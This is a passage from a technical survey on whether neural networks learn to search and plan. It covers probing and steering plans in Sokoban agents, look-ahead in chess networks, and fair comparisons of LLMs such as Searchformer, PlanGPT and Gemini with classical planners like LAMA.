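Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Ma and Sojoudi therefore also study how their two-layer network trains. They fix the first layer, choose the starting weights of the second, and train it on a single small graph whose vertices are renamed at random. They prove that, under these conditions, the probability of an illegal move tends to zero on every graph with the same number of vertices as training continues. This comes close to a classical guarantee for a trained network, but a language model trained on ordinary text meets none of the conditions.

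Their experiment with 16 vertices also shows how a test can miss a fault that affects only a rare kind of state. The network eventually chose correctly in all 64,325 test states. The last states it got right were those in which the current vertex had both an unvisited child and an edge back to its parent. These took about 500 times as much training as the rest, so a test with few such states could have passed the network far too early.

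In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study models that search a hidden tree. At each step, the model receives the states found so far and picks one it has not visited. The environment then reveals that state's children and a noisy estimate of its value. They prove that three layers can exactly implement a greedy rule, which picks an unvisited state whose parent had the best estimate. Twelve layers can implement strategies that walk down from the root at every step, including UCT, which balances promising branches against rarely visited ones. The proofs use an idealised Transformer whose width grows with the number of search steps.

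Kim and colleagues trained ordinary eight-layer Transformers, which the twelve-layer proof does not cover. After learning from 14,000 recorded searches, the networks matched the original strategies on all six performance measures, including how often they found the best reward. Kim and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the network and the original strategy gave to each possible next state. These were close for the greedy rule but differed much more for the strategies that start from the root, even though the scores matched.

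Part of this difference may be harmless, since several orders of visiting states can be equally good. The training data also left out the walk from the root, which the network in the proof outputs. Either way, equal scores did not show that the network had learned the same procedure. The networks also did worse as test conditions moved further from the training conditions.

Fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-8B on recorded searches raised its success rate from 26.2 to 50.0 per cent on a task of finding a target paper through a network of academic papers. Adding an external UCT search raised the fine-tuned model's rate to 54.8 per cent, an increase well within the margin of error.

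### Reading and altering a plan in Sokoban

The Sokoban agents from the section on loops learned from rewards alone, not by imitating a search, so any search inside them emerged during training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* looks for a plan by asking, for every square of the board, from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never".

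A linear probe, a very simple classifier, predicted the answers from the network's 32 activations at each square. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan in such an agent, and that plan predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead.

A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Similar probes trained on the raw board as a control did far worse. The network therefore represents its future moves, but it might not use this information to choose them.

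To test that, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route when they changed the activations in the network's last layer.

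| Route altered | Patterns from the probe | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent's choices therefore depend on the plan. But these figures measure how well an experimenter can steer the agent in 200 specially designed levels of each type, not how often its plans are correct. The decoded plans often had gaps, such as a missing arrow. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from selected examples in which the agent drops a blocked route and forms a longer one.

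### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one value per square. The researchers inspected them and identified 59 that store planned moves. One channel, for example, is active wherever a box will move down. Erasing what the 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

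Editing the box channels directly made the agent take a specified alternative move in 86.3 per cent of cases, and editing the agent's own channels did so in 53.2 per cent. Editing with probes instead worked in 82.5 per cent of cases for the box and 20.7 per cent for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also draw on channels that only correlate with the plan, so an accurate probe can point to the wrong part of a network.

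They then examined the weights that connect the channels and found counterparts to several parts of a search.

| Part of a search | How the network does it |
|---|---|
| Extending a path | Activity spreads from square to square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets |
| Stopping | Negative signals at walls and targets cancel further spreading |
| Backtracking | Negative signals travel back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another can form |
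| Choosing a path | The most active direction on a square suppresses the others |

In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that caused the suppression left both routes active. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

This is good evidence of a search-like process, but not of a complete search. Erasing a blocked path gives other paths a chance to form, but nothing in the described mechanism ensures that each alternative is tried, as an open list would. The network also evaluates routes crudely. It tends to prefer short ones because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because it calculates their lengths. The description is also incomplete, because twenty-one channels had no clear meaning.

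Knowing the mechanism helped repair one failure. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and its plans became unstable over longer distances. Making the path-extending connections 1.4 times stronger enabled the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a neural network guides a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested whether the network looks ahead without the tree search. The study replaced the network's activations for single squares with those from a slightly different position. Replacing the activations for the square of a future move often changed the network's choice of current move. The study followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

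*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the signs were weak at that distance. In positions with two good lines, disrupting a later move in one line often made the first move of the other more likely, which suggests that the network compares alternatives. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

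A network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's move-choosing part to its intermediate layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which this gave the correct move at an intermediate layer but the final output was wrong. The earlier evidence of look-ahead was also present in these puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them, and the last layers usually replaced the sacrifice with a quieter move.

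When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, the altered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The full program, with its tree search, also recovered the lost solutions if it had enough time, but the network's final preference made the search require more computation.

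## Comparing a neural model with a classical planner

Researchers often compare a neural planner with a classical one and report that the neural planner solves more tasks or needs fewer search steps. Whether such a claim holds depends on what each system had to produce, how long it could run and how the evaluator counted success. Katz and colleagues describe common mistakes in these comparisons, and their advice amounts to four conditions: the same problem, a strong baseline, declared budgets and a suitable score.

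### Conditions of a fair comparison

Both systems should solve the same computational problem. A planner that guarantees an optimal plan has to rule out every better one, which can take much longer than finding a plan. If an evaluator compares A\* with a model that may return any valid plan, A\* will look slow because it is solving a harder problem. LAMA is a better comparison because it looks for any plan first, then uses the remaining time to improve it.

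Papers should also state how the baseline planner was configured. Fast Downward, the most popular planning system, offers many search algorithms and heuristics, so readers can't tell from its name alone whether it was looking for a cheapest plan or any plan. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) specify that they ran its LAMA configuration for up to 600 seconds per problem. The best of their nine language models, all now old, solved 63.4 per cent of 93 competition problems, while Fast Downward failed on two. Pyperplan, a planner written for teaching, would have been too weak a baseline.

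Budgets include time, memory, hardware, the number of calls to the model and the number of samples per task. If only one part of the system is new, the evaluator can hold everything else fixed. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) does this for heuristics that a language model developed by repeated variation and selection. The best one solved 368 of 720 tasks, while the best of 19 standard heuristics solved 352. Both ran in the same planner, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. The gap is small, but a faster planner or a longer time limit can't explain it.

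### Coverage, plan quality and effort

Coverage treats all valid plans as equal. This suits optimal planning, where every plan should have the same cost, but in satisficing planning it hides large differences. The International Planning Competition therefore gives each solved task a quality score of

c\* / c,

where c is the cost of the system's plan and c\* is the lowest cost anyone has found for the task. An unsolved task scores 0. If the cheapest known plan costs 20, a plan that costs 25 scores 0.8. In the agile track, where only speed matters, time takes the place of cost.

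Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026), in *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, compare PlanGPT with two configurations of Fast Downward on coverage and quality. PlanGPT is a set of small networks modelled on GPT-2, one for each domain. They drew one plan per problem from PlanGPT. Each table cell gives coverage, then the average quality score.

| Domain | PlanGPT | Greedy search | A\* |
|---|---|---|---|
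| Blocksworld | 100%, 0.97 | 100%, 0.60 | 80%, 0.80 |
| Logistics | 43%, 0.37 | 100%, 0.99 | 71%, 0.71 |
| Floortile | 97%, 0.96 | 34%, 0.30 | 7%, 0.07 |

In Blocksworld, PlanGPT and greedy search have the same coverage, but greedy search returns much longer plans. The quality score of A\* equals its coverage because every plan it finds is optimal. Over all seven domains, greedy search has 88 per cent coverage and a total quality score of 5.36, compared with 79 per cent and 5.02 for PlanGPT. Abdelkader and colleagues conclude that PlanGPT is no better than greedy search. That is true of the totals, but PlanGPT is the better choice for Floortile problems.

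Katz and colleagues recommend measuring search effort by the number of expanded states in optimal search and generated states in satisficing search. They add that these counts are comparable only between runs of the same algorithm, for example to find out which of two heuristics guides it better.

### How Searchformer learned

The best-known claim that a network searches more efficiently than A\* comes from Lehnert and colleagues. Their final Sokoban network, Searchformer, solved 93.7 per cent of unseen puzzles optimally with up to 26.8 per cent fewer search steps than A\*. They trained it as follows:

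1. They placed a worker, two boxes, two docks and two extra wall squares at random on a seven-by-seven board, and kept the puzzle if A\* could solve it. Some traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens, so they left out every puzzle whose output was longer than 10,000.
2. They trained a network with 45 million parameters on the A\* traces and plans. The heuristic was the sum of the Manhattan distances from each box to its nearest dock, and A\* broke ties at random.
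3. The trained network wrote 32 outputs for each training puzzle. If the shortest output with an optimal plan was shorter than the original A\* output, it replaced that output in the training data.
4. They trained the network further on the new data, then repeated steps 3 and 4 twice.

The table gives the results on 200 new puzzles.

| Model | Parameters | Valid plan | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
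| Plans only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| A\* traces and plans | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, one round | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Searchformer, three rounds | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| A\* traces and plans | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Plans only | about 750 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

With the extra rounds, a small network performed about as well as much larger ones. The 93.7 per cent result has a standard error of 1.6 points over repeated training runs, so the small network was not clearly better.

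### One success in 64 attempts

The percentages don't describe single answers. As in some of their maze tests, Lehnert and colleagues counted a puzzle as optimally solved if any of 64 sampled outputs contained an optimal plan. If each sample has an independent probability p of being optimal, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴.

| Optimal plans per sample | Score with 64 samples |
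|---|---|
| 1% | 47% |
| 2% | 73% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 10% | 99.9% |

Searchformer's score of 93.7 per cent counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of 64 outputs is optimal. A model with a one-in-twenty chance of being right on each output would score higher. In practice, a model's chance of success varies between puzzles, so we can't work out from the score how often a single output is optimal. The average rate for single outputs could be anywhere from 1.5 per cent, if exactly one of the 64 outputs were optimal on each solved puzzle, to 93.7 per cent, if all 64 were.

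Someone could build a system that achieves the score by drawing 64 outputs, discarding the invalid plans and returning the lowest-cost plan that remains. Its answer would be optimal whenever any of the 64 was. But the user would not know which answers were optimal, and the system would have to generate 64 traces instead of one.

### Fewer steps than A\*

In this comparison, a "search step" is one token of the trace. For each puzzle, Lehnert and colleagues averaged the length of only the traces that led to an optimal plan, and compared it with the average trace length over the same number of A\* runs. They left out puzzles that the network never solved optimally. Traces that led to a valid but suboptimal plan were longer than those of A\*.

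The two headline figures therefore describe different systems, because the 93.7 per cent requires 64 outputs and the 26.8 per cent applies to one successful output. Even if all 64 traces were as short as the successful ones, they would contain about 64 × 0.732 ≈ 47 times as many tokens as one A\* trace. Each token also requires a pass through a neural network, whereas A\* needs only a few simple operations to record a state.

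Lehnert and colleagues also report a length ratio, which divides the length of the A\* trace by that of the network's shortest successful trace and averages the results. It rose from 0.92 before the extra rounds to 1.34 after three. Using the shortest of many traces favors the network, but the averages also show that its traces got shorter.

Only some ways of shortening a trace preserve optimality. A\* has to expand every state it finds with f below C, the cost of an optimal plan, because any of them might lead to a plan with a lower cost. It can only choose the order in which it expands states with equal f. The A\* runs here broke these ties at random, and choosing the shortest of 32 outputs favours lucky orders. The network may have learned to pick the tied state closest to the goal, which saves work without losing optimality. Ordinary A\* gets some of this benefit by preferring the tied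 state with the lower h, so it would have been a stronger baseline.

A network can also save steps by skipping states that must be expanded to prove a route optimal. On the map of Romania, a search that never expanded Pitesti would be shorter but would return the route of length 450. Nothing in the fine-tuning prevented the network from skipping such states.

### Rates and guarantees

Katz and colleagues reject both headline figures. They dismiss the success rate because it comes without a guarantee, and point out that a single suboptimal plan disqualifies a planner from the competition's optimal track. They also object to comparing search effort when only one system guarantees optimal plans, because the two solve different problems. They cite the paper as an example of why researchers should avoid claims of "Better Planning".

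The second objection seems right, because a network that offers no proof of optimality can simply leave out the work of finding one.

The success rate is still useful to someone whose puzzles come from the same distribution, here solvable two-box puzzles with fairly short traces. But the table of results should also include A\*, which scores 100 per cent because the test contains only puzzles it had already solved. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that simple symbolic solvers handle these tasks easily, and they present their work as a proof of concept.

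### When sixty seconds decide the result

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found a cheap way to check optimality. They built Blocksworld tasks whose lowest cost follows from a formula. In three of their four test sets, each goal block starts in its own tower, and the goal is to stack these blocks on each other. Every block on top of a goal block has to move, which takes two actions, and every goal block except the lowest has to move once. With k goal blocks, the lowest cost is

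2 × (number of blocks to clear away) + 2 × (k − 1).

In one task, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16. Moving a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan, which moves these ten blocks and then b3, has 22 actions.

The researchers gave the tasks to Gemini 3 Pro and LAMA.

| Test set | Tasks | Gemini: valid plans | Gemini: optimal plans | LAMA: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
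| Everything grows together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| More goal blocks | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Higher towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Two goal blocks per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Bohnet and colleagues conclude that classical planners hit a "hard wall" where Gemini can still plan optimally. But they gave LAMA only 60 seconds per task and report no time limit for Gemini. A\* with an admissible heuristic, also limited to 60 seconds, solved at most one task. With 30 minutes, LAMA found Blocksworld plans of up to 1,194 actions on the tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, so the point at which a planner fails depends on its time limit.

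The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a short program that clears the goal blocks and then stacks them. This program would solve every task in the first three sets optimally, because it takes exactly the actions that the formula counts. Gemini's plans show that it can carry out such a rule over hundreds of actions, which is impressive but isn't evidence of better search. Its reasoning grew steadily by about 47 tokens per action, as one would expect from a rule. In the last set, where the simple rule wastes moves, only 5 of Gemini's 18 valid plans were optimal.

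### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues come much closer to a fair comparison. Any valid plan counted as a solution for both the planners and the models, and VAL checked the models' answers. The planners were LAMA and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar (agile track) and Scorpion Maidu (satisficing track). Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The models had one attempt and no tools, and their prompt contained the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes.

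The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. The last column is for obfuscated versions of the same tasks.

| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
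| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any single planner. Earlier models had improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 matched LAMA.

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 45 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu across four domains and 34 fewer across the other four. Without Childsnack, where Gemini solved 21 more, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Gemini did best where plans repeat a pattern of actions. Compared with the planners, it did worst in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide the work.

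Chance may also have affected the results, because each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with normal ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner. Random names are unlikely to make planning easier, so results in a single domain can probably shift by several tasks from run to run. Repeated runs would show whether the lead of 11 is stable.

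Running all three planners on every task would give a stronger classical baseline. It would solve at least as many tasks in each domain as the best planner for that domain, or at least 253 in total. This would take three processor cores and 24 GiB of memory, still far less than the models need.

### What the models lose without names

Obfuscation hurt the weaker models most.

| Model | Normal names | Random names | Change |
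|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the obfuscated domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport), so it might have drawn on tasks it had seen in training. The scores show little evidence of this. With obfuscation, its total fell from 104 to 97 solved tasks in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised, a loss of seven in each group. If recognition had helped much, the total should have fallen more in the unrecognised domains. The model did use many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

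### The cost of a plan

The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, whereas language models need clusters of graphics processors (GPUs). DeepSeek-R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, over 125 times the memory each planner had. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even when they solve as many tasks.

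The result is therefore about coverage under two very different budgets, and we can't tell from it what the planners could do with the models' hardware. More memory would help a search that had run out of it, but state spaces grow exponentially, so a budget a hundred times larger may let the planners solve only a few more tasks.

In the abstract of his talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Seipp, one of the three researchers, writes that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice" and suggests having it build planners instead. Katz, Kokel and colleagues also favour this approach in *Planning in the LLM Era* (2026), because the finished planner hardly needs the model when it runs. On a public *leaderboard* of model-written heuristics, greedy search with heuristics by GPT-5 solves 450 of 720 tasks, or 63 per cent. GPT-5 solved 57 per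 cent when it wrote the plans itself, but on a different set of tasks from the same eight domains, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The totals above date from early 2026 and probably understate what current models can do. Models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro now exist, such as GPT 6 Sol, which Armony and colleagues tested on other tasks.

### Why the 8-puzzle results look so different

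Schepanowski and Ling found that no model solved more than 30 per cent of their 8-puzzles on the first attempt. The larger study also tested two of their models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results.

| | 360 planning tasks | 50 8-puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% (Sokoban: 33%) | 8–30%, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% (Sokoban: 24%) | 0–2% |
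| Form of the answer | complete PDDL actions | numbers of the tiles to move |
| Return to an earlier state | allowed | ends the attempt |
| Limits | the provider's default output length | 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes |

The type of task explains much of the gap for GPT-5. The 57 per cent of tasks it solved include all 45 Spanner tasks, where plans follow a pattern. In Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a task unsolvable, it solved a third of the tasks, close to its best result on the 8-puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on the 8-puzzle than in Sokoban, so something else must have contributed.

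The answer format is one possible explanation. A PDDL action for a sliding tile would typically name the tile, the square it leaves and the square it enters, so the model would restate part of the board with every move. The basic 8-puzzle prompt asked for only tile numbers in the answer, without positions or intermediate boards. A reasoning model can still track the board before it answers, but a list of tile numbers won't help the model if it loses track of the board.

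The ban on repeated boards makes the 8-puzzle test stricter than VAL, which accepts a valid plan even if it returns to an earlier state. This can't explain Gemini's low score, because most of its first attempts ended with an illegal move. An evaluator could separate these causes by writing the same 50 puzzles in PDDL, giving them to the same models with the larger study's prompt, and checking the plans with VAL.

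Newer models may close the gap. Gemini 2.5 solved 161 of the 360 tasks and Gemini 3.1 solved 245, but the 8-puzzle study didn't include 3.1. The classical result is less likely to change, because iterative deepening A\*, which Schepanowski and Ling used to compute the solution lengths for their hints, finds a shortest solution to every solvable board.

### Higher coverage without a guarantee

A model can solve more tasks than a planner and still lack every guarantee the planner has. LAMA's search is complete, so with enough time and memory it would solve every task that has a plan, but it left 156 of the 360 tasks unsolved within the 30-minute limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro left only 115 unsolved, but how it would do with more time is unknown. For optimal planning, Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that has a model generate the whole plan and guarantees that the plan is optimal.

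A program could combine the two by prompting the model for a plan, returning it if VAL accepts it, and running the planners otherwise. Together, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the three planners would solve at least 282 of these tasks, counting only the best system in each domain. The combination would be sound, and it would be complete as long as LAMA is allowed to keep searching.
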